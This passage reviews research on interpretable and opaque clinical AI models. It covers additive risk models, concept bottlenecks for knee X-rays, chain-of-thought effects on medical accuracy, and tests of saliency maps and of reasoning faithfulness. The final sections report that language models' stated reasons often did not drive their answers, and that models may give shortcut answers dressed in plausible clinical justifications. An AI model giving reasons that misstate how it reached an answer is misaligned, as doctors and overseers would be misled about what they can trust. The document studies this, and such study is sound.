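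The computer first learns all the single curves, building each one from many small decision trees. It then ranks every pair of variables by how much a joint term would reduce the remaining errors. The 46 variables form 1,035 pairs, and the researchers kept ten after tests on held-back parts of the training data, which gave the finished model 56 terms. In the grid that combined age with cancer, risk rose with age in patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest in the youngest.

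In the pneumonia model, the starting value is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 degrees adds at least 1. If the other terms are all zero, an 86-year-old with that fever has a total of about −0.85, or a 30% chance of dying. For a 68-year-old woman with the same fever, age adds almost nothing, so her total is about −1.2 and her chance of dying is 23%. A doctor can check each step of this sum, which is exactly how the model calculates the risk.

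The paper also tests the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The data covered 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing, with 3,956 variables. The AUCs were as follows.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
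| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The additive model with pairs slightly outperformed them on pneumonia and tied with them on readmission. Logistic regression did worst on both tasks, so a study that used it as the only interpretable model would have found a loss of accuracy from interpretability that the additive model avoids.

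The pneumonia differences are small, though. With about 450 deaths among the test patients, chance could move any of those AUCs by roughly 0.02, although differences between models tested on the same patients vary less. The logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it used age bands and similar ranges drawn up by medical experts, while the additive model used the exact numbers. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the experts' ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression. They do not say how carefully they tuned the two opaque methods, and they did not include a new neural network.

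The additive model had learned the asthma pattern too. An expert can delete its asthma curve, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other curves. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from correlated variables, such as wheezing.

Reading the curves also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that whoever prepared the records had coded all rates between 40 and 120 as zero, along with the missing ones. The earlier team was right to suspect that asthma was not the only misleading pattern, but it did not notice the others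 even though it had interpretable models of the same patients. An interpretable model therefore still needs somebody to read it closely, preferably as curves rather than as hundreds of rules.

Larger models are harder to inspect. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each one contributed to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the largest contributions came from 40 past hospital stays, 19 of them in the last year. This explains the individual prediction well, but a dangerous curve that affects few patients could go unnoticed among thousands of others. The curves also describe correlations, as the researchers stress, so they do not show what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment.

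### Many tables at once

Two data sets are too few to show what usually happens, but *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 studies that had tried both methods on the same clinical question. The reviewers judged 145 of the studies' 282 comparisons to be at low risk of bias. In those 145, the average difference in AUC was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18 on a transformed scale. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, that interval corresponds to an average AUC for machine learning between 0.77 and 0.83.

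In the other 137 comparisons, machine learning did better by 0.34 on the same scale, enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. The reviewers counted a comparison as biased if, for instance, the researchers validated the models badly, gave them different variables, or treated continuous measurements differently for each. By that standard, both pneumonia comparisons with logistic regression look doubtful. The apparent benefit of complex models in this literature came largely from biased comparisons.

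The review supports a narrower conclusion than its title. Its "machine learning" category included single decision trees, which people can often read, so it did not strictly compare interpretable models with opaque ones. Half the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and flexible models are least likely to show an advantage in small samples. Most of the studies did not report calibration, so a loss in the quality of the predicted probabilities could have gone unnoticed. The review also left out images and free text, where the case for deep networks is strongest.

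It covered papers from 2016 and 2017, and both interpretable and opaque models have improved since then. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 public tabular datasets. It tuned all of them, which took 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The datasets came from many fields, not just medicine, but the study avoids the main weakness of the older comparisons, which was uneven tuning.

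A newer opaque model, TabPFN, may weaken the argument that small samples favour simple models. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, trained it on millions of artificial tables, so it has already learned what tables tend to look like and can make predictions from a new one without a separate round of training. On data sets of up to 10,000 rows, it beat boosted trees and other established methods by a wide margin. These results are not specifically about hospital records, and they do not by themselves establish how far TabPFN would beat a well-tuned additive model on a clinical problem. Anyone who now claims that interpretability does not reduce accuracy on small clinical tables should include such a model in the comparison.

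### Knee X-rays through a bottleneck

For the pneumonia data, people had read the chest X-rays and recorded the findings. A model that starts from the image has to read it itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model can do this by identifying findings that radiologists name.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from a large American study of people at risk of knee osteoarthritis, in which cartilage wears away and the bones change shape. The task was to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of how severe the disease looks on an X-ray. They used a version of the grade that runs from 0 to 3.

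For each X-ray, radiologists had also scored ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. An image network learned to predict these ten scores from the X-ray. A second, much smaller network then predicted the grade from the ten scores alone. The "standard" comparison model used the same kind of image network but predicted the grade directly from the X-ray.

The researchers measured root mean squared error, a typical distance between the predicted grade and the radiologists' grade that gives extra weight to large misses. The standard model's error was 0.441. The bottleneck model's error was 0.418 when the second network learned from the first one's predicted findings or the two learned together, and 0.435 when the second network learned from the radiologists' own scores. Forcing the prediction through ten named findings did not make it less accurate here, and two of the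 three versions did slightly better than the standard model.

The bottleneck's small advantage probably came from its extra training information. It had ten findings to learn from for every X-ray, while the standard model had only the grade. Koh and colleagues trained an unrestricted network that learned the findings as a side task, and it scored 0.425, close to the best bottlenecks. One version of the bottleneck, trained on about a quarter of the X-rays, did as well as the standard model trained on all of them. A hospital with few X-rays might therefore gain more from asking radiologists to mark findings than from collecting more X-rays.

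### When the doctor corrects a finding

Suppose the first network scores a flaw in the image as a bone spur. A radiologist who notices the error can change that score, and the second network then recalculates the grade. She can't make this correction in the standard model because it has no separate score for bone spurs.

Koh and colleagues simulated correcting the network's score for each finding by replacing it with the score recorded in the data. They corrected the findings in the same order for every patient. Correcting the first two of the ten findings reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

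The experiment used a simulated clinician that always gave the recorded answer. A real radiologist would sometimes give a different one, and would sometimes make a correct score worse, which the simulated clinician never did. Radiologists also use these findings directly when they assign the grade, so correcting a finding supplies part of the answer. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a bottleneck model together might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would take careful human studies.

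Correcting the findings can also make the grade less accurate. In one version, the researchers trained the two networks together and gave much more weight to the grade than to the findings. The score labelled "bone spur" then no longer matched what radiologists mean by a bone spur, and replacing the scores with the true ones slightly increased the error. The labels in an interpretable model can therefore be inaccurate, so someone has to test the predicted findings as well as the final prediction. The second step is also less transparent than a points rule because it was itself a small neural network. A doctor can change a finding and see how the grade changes, but cannot add up the reasons on paper. When the researchers replaced this network with a simple weighted sum, accuracy before any correction was similar, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

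### Where the named findings run out

The knee grade is an unusually favourable target for a bottleneck. *ClinNet* (2026), a paper on grading the same disease, describes the grade as a visual judgment of features such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs, on which radiologists often disagree, particularly in early disease. If the grade summarises the same findings the bottleneck uses, restricting the model to those findings should discard little useful information. A patient's pain or need for surgery may depend on more than those findings, so a bottleneck could discard more of the information needed to predict it.

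In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) used knee X-rays from the same study to train a network to predict how much pain patients reported instead of the radiologists' grade. Black patients reported more pain than others. Standard severity grades accounted for 9% of that gap, and the network's predictions for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the usual grading leaves out. Pierson and colleagues did not test a concept bottleneck, but one restricted to the usual grades would lose this information. A longer list of findings might recover some of it.

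Koh and colleagues found a loss of accuracy in a task outside medicine, identifying 200 species of bird from photographs. The bottleneck did this using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The standard model got 17.5% of the photographs wrong. The bottleneck got 19.9% wrong when its two parts learned together and about 24% when they learned separately. When the researchers changed the kind of background behind each species between training and testing, the standard model got 63% wrong and the bottlenecks 48% to 50%. The standard model did worse because it had relied more on the background. This supports the idea that named findings can make a model more stable, though the researchers caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and changes involved.

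*A Case-Based Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Classification of Mass Lesions in Digital Mammography* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes the prototype model whose prospects Grote discusses. The network compares parts of a breast lump with parts of lumps in its training images, and uses the similarities to classify the lump's edge as smooth, blurred or spiky. It then predicts from the edge whether the lump is malignant. A radiologist can check whether the earlier lumps really resemble the new one.

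The model classified the edges of lumps at least as accurately as opaque networks did, even though the researchers had few images. Radiologists' detailed markings on some of those images helped to make up for the small number. But the edge is a finding that radiologists already name, and cancer is harder to predict. A prediction based on the edge alone also leaves out the lump's shape and density, which radiologists consider too. Equal accuracy on the edge therefore doesn't establish that the model can get from an image to a diagnosis without losing accuracy.

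### The loss by type of data

In the table, a loss means that the interpretable model predicted worse than the opaque one on the same cases.

| Data | Interpretable and opaque models | Loss | Were both sides tuned equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, 14,199 pneumonia patients | Logistic regression and neural network | About 0.02 in AUC; no significant difference in deaths among low-risk patients (Cooper and colleagues) | No; different variables, and the network had mostly typical settings |
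| Records of 2,287 pneumonia patients | Logistic regression and neural network | 0.09 in AUC | No; the network had extra training techniques and more variables |
| The 14,199 pneumonia patients again | Additive model with pairs and boosted trees | None; ahead by 0.008 in AUC (Caruana and colleagues) | Unclear; tuning of the boosted trees not described |
| Hospital records, readmission | Additive model with pairs and boosted trees | Less than 0.001 in AUC (Caruana and colleagues) | Unclear, for the same reason |
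| Clinical tables in 71 studies | Logistic regression and machine learning | None on average in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias | Often not in the other 137, where machine learning led |
| 20 public tables, mostly not clinical | Additive models and common machine-learning methods | No strict trade-off | Yes |
| Knee X-rays, severity grade | Concept bottleneck and standard network | None; error of 0.418 to 0.435 against 0.441 (Koh and colleagues) | Similar networks, but the bottleneck had extra labels |
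| Bird photographs | Concept bottleneck and standard network | 2 to 7 percentage points more errors; 13 to 15 fewer when backgrounds changed (Koh and colleagues) | Similar networks, but the bottleneck had extra labels |
| Mammograms, edge of the lump | Prototype network and opaque networks | None | Not fully; the prototype network also learned from detailed markings |

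## Language and image models told to reason before they answer

In theory, written reasons could help or harm a language model's answer. Researchers have measured the effect by having the same model answer the same questions with and without written reasons.

### Ninety-five models and two prompts

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 language models on 87 tasks, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The texts came from hospital records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Depending on the task, the model had to assign a single label (such as a diagnosis), list the drugs or events in a note, write a summary, or answer a question. For each task, the researchers used one prompt to request only the answer, in a fixed format, and another to request a step-by-step solution with a detailed analysis before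 the result. They scored only the final answer.

Asking models for their reasoning steps lowered the average score for 82 of the 95. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, fell from 44.2 to 42.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest answer-only score, 44.8, and dropped to 43.3. The other 13 models improved, but 10 gained less than one point, and the largest gain was 2.2. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so some of the small changes may be due to chance, but it is much harder to explain the drop in so many models that way.

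The result held when the prompts were reworded. Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts, including one that told the model to reason "like a clinical expert", and tested them on four strong models. In all 16 comparisons, the step-by-step prompt scored 1.2 to 3.4 points lower.

They also report that weaker models' scores fell more, but this is true only in percentage terms. The strongest fifth of the models lost 5.8% of their score on average (about 2.4 points), and the weakest fifth lost 9.9% (less than 2 points). The weakest models' percentage loss was larger only because their scores were so low to begin with. The study is therefore poor evidence that the problem will disappear as models improve.

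### What went wrong in the reasoning

For four of the models, Wu and colleagues divided the cases in each task into ten equal groups by how many words of reasoning the model wrote, then compared the two prompts on the same cases. GPT-4o lost roughly 5% of its score in the group with its shortest reasoning and 15% in the group with its longest. For Me-LLaMA, a medical model, the loss grew from about 5% to 22%.

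This is consistent with errors accumulating over a long chain of steps, but it is only a correlation. Comparing the prompts on the same cases accounts for the possibility that models write more about cases that are hard under either prompt. It does not account for cases that are easy to answer at a glance but hard to reason through in words, or for a model that writes more because it is already making errors. To test whether length itself makes answers worse, researchers would have to control it, for example by limiting the model to 50 words on a random half of the cases.

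The team also used a program that recognises medical concepts to compare each piece of reasoning with the patient's text. They measured coverage, the share of concepts in the patient's text that the reasoning also mentions, and overlap, the share of all concepts in the two texts that appear in both. When coverage and overlap were higher, scores were higher under both prompts and the step-by-step prompt did less harm. Wrong answers more often followed reasoning full of numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count.

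Wu and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's o3, to classify the mistakes in the reasoning for three tasks based on hospital records, two on diagnosis and one on predicting death. It found unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's texts and in 23% to 28% of those from the other three models. Me-LLaMA also left out important facts in 88% of its texts and did not finish its reasoning in 97%. A clinician who checked a sample noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past condition as current.

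The clinician agreed with at least 97% of o3's error flags in each category. That figure does not measure how many errors o3 missed. An error in the text also may not explain a wrong answer, since the model might have given the same answer without writing out any reasoning.

### How much of the loss comes from reasoning

Part of the loss may come from the scoring. For summaries and answers to questions, Wu and colleagues measured how many words and phrases the model's answer shared with a reference answer. If the reference is "no sign of pneumonia", the answer "the lungs are clear" shares no words with it, while "a sign of pneumonia" shares three out of four and means the opposite. After writing a page of analysis, a model may phrase its final answer differently and lose points without being less correct. The diagnosis tasks don't have this problem because the team scored them by accuracy,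 but the headline figures average over every kind of task.

Unusable output is probably a bigger problem. A scoring program has to find the final answer in what the model writes, and it may fail if the reasoning never ends or the answer is in the wrong format. If 8% of GPT-4o's step-by-step answers had been unusable and the rest exactly as good as its direct answers, its score would have dropped from 44.2 to 40.7, which is as much as it actually dropped. The team left out models with more than 10% unusable answers when it analysed medical concepts, but not when it calculated the headline scores. An unusable answer is still a failure for the doctor, but a hospital can fix it by having the software ask again. That would not help if the reasoning had led the model to the wrong diagnosis.

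A third complication is that developers trained some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to think at length before answering, and these models probably do so under either prompt. For them, the experiment tests the effect of asking for visible reasons in addition to that thinking.

The study's scores make it possible to separate the two, because the team ran several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with thinking mode both on and off. The table shows three of these models.

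| Model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, steps requested | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |

In each row, turning on thinking mode raised the answer-only score, and asking for steps lowered the score. Thinking mode helped all eight Qwen3 models that the team tested with and without it, by about 2 to 6 points. So the study's title is an overstatement. On these clinical texts, models did better when they reasoned as they were trained to, and usually did worse when a prompt asked them to write out steps for a reader.

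A hospital that must show its doctors a model's reasons has to ask the model for steps, much as a researcher does, unless it shows them the model's thinking text, which may or may not contain the real reasons. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its results don't establish how large the loss would be today.

### An image model trained both ways

A model may explain medical images badly simply because it was never trained to do so. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training two versions of the same small model, one to reason before answering and one to answer immediately. The model, Qwen2-VL-2B, has 2 billion parameters and accepts both images and text. The questions were multiple choice and covered eight types of medical image, including X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and ultrasound.

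For each training question, each version produced four responses, a simple program scored them, and training made the responses with above-average scores more likely. The reasoning version earned one point for putting its thinking and its answer between the correct markers, and another for choosing the right letter. The immediate version earned a point for choosing the right letter, but if it wrote anything outside the answer markers, even a sentence of reasoning, the program treated the answer as missing and gave it zero.

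Lai and colleagues trained each version on one type of image at a time and tested it on all eight. Averaged over every combination, the reasoning version got 69.91% of the questions right and the version that answered immediately got 72.48%. The untrained model got 38.11%. Both trained versions were right more than 92% of the time on the type of image they had trained on, so most of the difference arose on unfamiliar types, where the reasoning version averaged about 66% and the immediate version about 69%.

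Ultrasound was the exception, where the reasoning version scored 57.31% and the one that answered immediately scored 54.43%. Some individual differences were much larger. After training on MRI scans, the reasoning version scored ten points higher on ultrasound but 17 points lower on CT. Since the results vary this much in both directions, an average gap of 2.6 points could be partly due to chance in training.

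When the researchers trained the models on one type of question instead of one type of image, the gap shrank to 0.58 points, with scores of 74.64% with reasoning and 75.22% without. Models trained on questions about diagnosis scored higher with reasoning (81.64%) than without it (80.07%), mainly because the reasoning models scored ten points higher on grading lesions.

The researchers suspect that the model reasoned the way it had learned to from everyday pictures and text. Nobody had shown it how a radiologist reasons, and neither reward depended on whether the reasoning made medical sense. In one published example, the model writes that the abnormality on an abdominal CT scan is "not immediately clear", mentions a large dense mass, and picks urinary stones, which is correct. The comparison therefore applies to a very small model with no instruction in medical reasoning, and does not show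 that a model trained on good medical explanations would also do worse.

A larger model gave mixed results. In *GMAI-VL-R1*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with similar rewards for reasoning, then tested it with and without written steps. The steps raised accuracy from 54.67% to 57.73% on the health questions in MMMU, a test that resembles university exams. They lowered it from 45.07% to 43.14% on GMAI-MMBench, which consists mostly of recognising things in medical images. The gain amounts to only four or five more correct answers out of 150, whereas the loss is based on 4,550 questions. Su and colleagues found that some failures came from long or repetitive output that never reached the correct answer. Before the training, written steps had made no difference on the exam questions and had helped with the images, so the effect can change direction even within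 one model.

### Findings written by experts and by models

If written reasoning lowers accuracy on images, the model may be describing the images wrongly or drawing the wrong conclusions from its description. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, tested these two steps separately. Their test, MedThinkVQA, contains 720 teaching cases from Eurorad, a database run by the European Society of Radiology, with about eight images per case. The model reads the patient's history, looks at the images and picks one of five diagnoses. The researchers removed cases that every model in a group of text-only models could solve. The best model, Claude 4.6 Opus, was right in 57.2% of the cases. Two doctors got 77.1% on a sample of 96 cases.

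Each Eurorad case comes with an expert's captions for the images and a summary of what they show together. On 200 randomly chosen cases, Yao and colleagues gave four models the images and this summary. In other runs, the models first wrote their own captions, summary or both, then used that text with the images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from when the models had only the images.

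| Model | With the expert's summary | With the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | +41.5 | −3.5 to −12.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | +50.5 | −3.0 to −6.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | +41.5 | −6.5 to −12.0 |
| GPT-5 | +42.0 | −7.0 to −9.5 |

GPT-5's score rose from about 46% to about 88% when it was given the expert's summary. Evidently it could get from good findings to a diagnosis, but it couldn't write good findings. When it wrote its own, it still had all the images, but it may have relied too much on its mistaken description of them.

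The errors in the models' reasoning support the same conclusion. Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found mistakes in 44 of the steps. In about three quarters of those 44, the model had misread an image.

The expert summaries probably exaggerate how much better vision would help. The experts had already solved the cases when they wrote them, and some summaries come close to naming the answer. In one accident case, the summary describes urine leaking from a breach where the kidney joins the ureter, and the correct option is a tear at that junction. The half of the experiment in which a model wrote its own findings doesn't have this problem, because the model did not know the diagnosis.

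The results suggest that a hospital should be careful about making a model report its findings before it diagnoses the 68-year-old woman with the cough. If the model wrongly reports that her right lung is clear, it may then miss the pneumonia it would otherwise have detected. A radiologist could prevent this by correcting the findings before the model continues, as in the knee experiment of Koh and colleagues, but the radiologist would then be doing much of the work.

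### More thinking in current models

Since 2025, users of many models have been able to choose how much a model reasons before it answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) describes the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models, and notes that OpenAI has not published how the settings work. Comparing settings is cleaner than comparing two prompts, because the model and the wording of the question stay the same.

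Yao and colleagues used such settings on all 720 of their cases. The table compares accuracy with little or no reasoning to accuracy with the most reasoning they tried.

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.9% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 32.5% | 30.0% |
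| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.3% | 32.9% |

GPT-5.2 diagnosed 38 more patients correctly at its highest reasoning setting than it did without reasoning, and most of that gain, 35 patients, was already present at the medium setting. With reasoning, the smallest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy fell almost to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Yao and colleagues explain that a model that reads images poorly repeats its misreadings as it reasons, which reinforces them. Endless or repetitive output, which Su and colleagues saw in their own model, might also account for some of the drop.

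GPT-5 models gained accuracy on these cases from thinking before they answered, but lost accuracy when they wrote out the findings first. One plausible reason is that free reasoning lets a model look for whatever would separate the five possible diagnoses, return to the images and revise its answer. A model that must first write a caption or a summary describes the images before comparing the diagnoses, and then treats its description as evidence. The experiments did not test this explanation. If it is correct, hospitals should worry less about reasoning itself than about rules that fix what a model has to write and in what order.

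On text-only medical questions, models also did better when they thought more but worse when asked to explain their steps. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, ran OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at medium and high reasoning effort, and both did better at high. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the same two models lost 4.2 and 5.1 points when a prompt asked for visible steps. The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it matches the Qwen3 results, where the tasks were identical.

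Comparisons of newer models come mostly from outside medicine. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tests models on tasks that take many steps. One version of GPT-5.6 scored 25.3% without reasoning and 96.7% at its highest reasoning setting on one set of tasks, and 64% and 90% on another. Doctors rarely ask for work of this kind in a single question, but the results show how badly a current model can do on long tasks without reasoning.

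More reasoning can still lower accuracy. *CaveBench* (2026) contains puzzles that require a model to work out a sequence of six physical events. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 59.5% of them at low reasoning effort, 67% at medium and 74% at high. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 15.5% at low effort to 21.5% at medium, then fell to 8% at high, although it wrote only about 10% more. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the highest setting is best, even for a recent model, and would have to test each setting on its own cases.

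### Which clinical tasks gain

The best results for reasoning come from exam questions, but these results are also the easiest to overinterpret. According to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 answered 95.84% of a set of American medical licensing questions correctly, nearly five percentage points more than GPT-4o. On the harder MedXpertQA, it led by about 26 points on questions that require reasoning. GPT-5 reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not, but the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 also led by 25 points on the MedXpertQA questions labelled as testing understanding, so better reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparisons of one model at two settings are stronger evidence, and they show smaller gains.

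Such gains may also shrink in hospitals. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, but a doctor has to work out which facts matter and whether to order another test. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test built from real hospital data, on which models did markedly worse than on exams.

Asking a model to show its steps does the clearest harm when the task is to find facts in a patient's record. If a doctor wants to know which antibiotics the 68-year-old woman has had before, the answer is in her notes, and a model that writes a paragraph of analysis could confuse an old prescription with a current one. Thinking mode can still help weaker models with work like this, but strong models have little to gain from thinking longer about a question they can answer at once. *English Word Sense Disambiguation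 in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. With more reasoning, the small GPT-5 Nano improved from 77% to 84.3%, while GPT-5.5 went only from 95% to 95.6% and Grok 4.3 slipped from 93.1% to 92.9%.

Writing down the steps should help when the model calculates the woman's antibiotic dose. But in the study by Wu and colleagues, numbers were more common in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers counted only numbers that the model had not copied from the patient's text, and they did not report whether these came from calculations. Ren and colleagues describe MedRaC, a system that reduces arithmetic errors by looking up the medical formula and using computer code to do the calculation. Its steps are also easy for a doctor to check.

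With her X-ray, the effect of reasoning before answering depends on how well the model reads images. A strong model will probably do somewhat better, and a weak one may do much worse. The hospital should not make either one list findings first unless it has checked that the model's findings are reliable. If the doctor wants an explanation in any of these tasks, the hospital can let the model reason, take its answer and only then ask for an explanation, which may not be true.

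## Tests of whether an explanation matches the prediction

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something, such as the network or the patient's data, and checking whether the explanation and the output respond as they should. Reading the explanation is not enough, because a false one can be as convincing as a true one.

### How a saliency map is made

The simplest saliency map shows how much the pneumonia score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening one pixel in the lower right lung adds 0.002 to the score and brightening one in the corner adds 0.0001, the map colours the first pixel more strongly. The software that trains a network can calculate these figures for every pixel at once.

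Grad-CAM, which radiology researchers often use, works from one of the network's last layers instead. By then the network has condensed the X-ray into a coarse grid, often 7 squares by 7, and each square records how strongly various learned patterns appear there. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by how much it raises the pneumonia score, adds up the weighted patterns in each square, and stretches the grid back over the X-ray. On a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray, each square of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the maps look like soft blobs.

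Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can explain a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so its map should look different. Maps of how strongly each pixel affects the output did change, as did maps from Grad-CAM. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers. Guided backpropagation mostly traces edges in the image, and the researchers got similar images from an edge detector that doesn't use the network. On a chest X-ray, such a map would outline the ribs and heart whatever the network had learned.

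A method that fails this test is not explaining the network's prediction. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method does explain it, because a map of random dots, redrawn each time, would also change and so pass.

### Maps and radiologists' markings

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) applied the scrambling test to eight saliency-map methods on chest X-rays. Five failed on images of collapsed lungs and two failed on images of pneumonia. The researchers also checked whether each map marked the same area as radiologists had, and whether it stayed similar when they retrained the network or used a different network design. Every method failed at least one test.

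The researchers scored the maps' agreement with the radiologists from 0 to 1, with high scores when the pixels a map coloured most strongly were mostly ones the radiologists had marked. The eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for collapsed lungs and between 0.160 and 0.519 for pneumonia. Networks that the researchers had trained specifically to find the abnormal area scored 0.404 and 0.596, respectively. Those networks had the advantage of learning from radiologists' markings, but their scores show that the images contained enough information to do better than the eight methods did.

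*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality, and a second group marked the same images independently. All seven methods agreed with the first group less well than the second group did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a map made of large squares.

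A map may agree poorly with radiologists' markings because it misidentifies the parts of the image the network used, or because it correctly shows that the network used the wrong parts. Good agreement doesn't show that a map is faithful either. The 68-year-old woman's map would have scored well because it coloured her lung, although the network had relied on the printed letters. Comparing maps with radiologists' markings therefore tests whether the maps would help someone find the disease, but only a test that changes the network or the image can show whether the maps are faithful.

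These studies examined image networks from before 2022. Most newer tests concern the written reasons that language models give.

### Removing the findings a model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered in up to five steps and had to support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one of those quotations in the question and asked it again. If the answer changed, they counted the step as causal. This test checks whether the model's answer depended on the finding cited in its reasoning, without changing the written reasoning itself.

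Only 10% to 12% of the steps were causal. The paper also concludes that removing the cited findings helped more often than it harmed, which would be strange if the models had relied on them. A removal made ChatGPT-5's answer wrong about 5% of the time when it had been correct, and corrected it about 31% of the time when it had been wrong.

The second percentage comes from only the eight questions ChatGPT-5 got wrong. (Claude got 14 wrong and Gemini 11.) The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two percentages excludes zero only for ChatGPT-5, where it runs from 2 to 54 points. The larger percentage also represents fewer answers, because 31% of ChatGPT-5's eight wrong answers is between two and three gained, while 5% of its 92 correct answers is between four and five lost. On balance, removals lowered average accuracy for all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, from 86%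 to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini.

A similar experiment on six other models produced a higher figure. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked each model 150 questions from the same collection and had it list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the mention of one concept at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts overall, 21.2% when the model's original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox, and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

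Some of these answers would probably have changed even if the researchers had asked the same question again without removing anything. The paper describes no such control, but two of its other experiments give an idea of what one would have found. In one, each model answered each question ten times. In the other, GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions while keeping all the clinical details. The table gives the percentage of answers that differed in each case.

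| Model | Same question repeated | Question reworded | One cited concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For three of the models, removing a concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The comparison is rough, since rewording alters the whole text and may distort it, while a removal alters one part. But it suggests that many of the changes occurred because the models had low confidence in their answers. Low confidence could also explain much of the correctness paradox, since models presumably have less confidence in their wrong answers, which any edit would then change more easily. The paper's data fit this explanation, because removals changed answers more often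 on harder questions and on questions that a model answered inconsistently.

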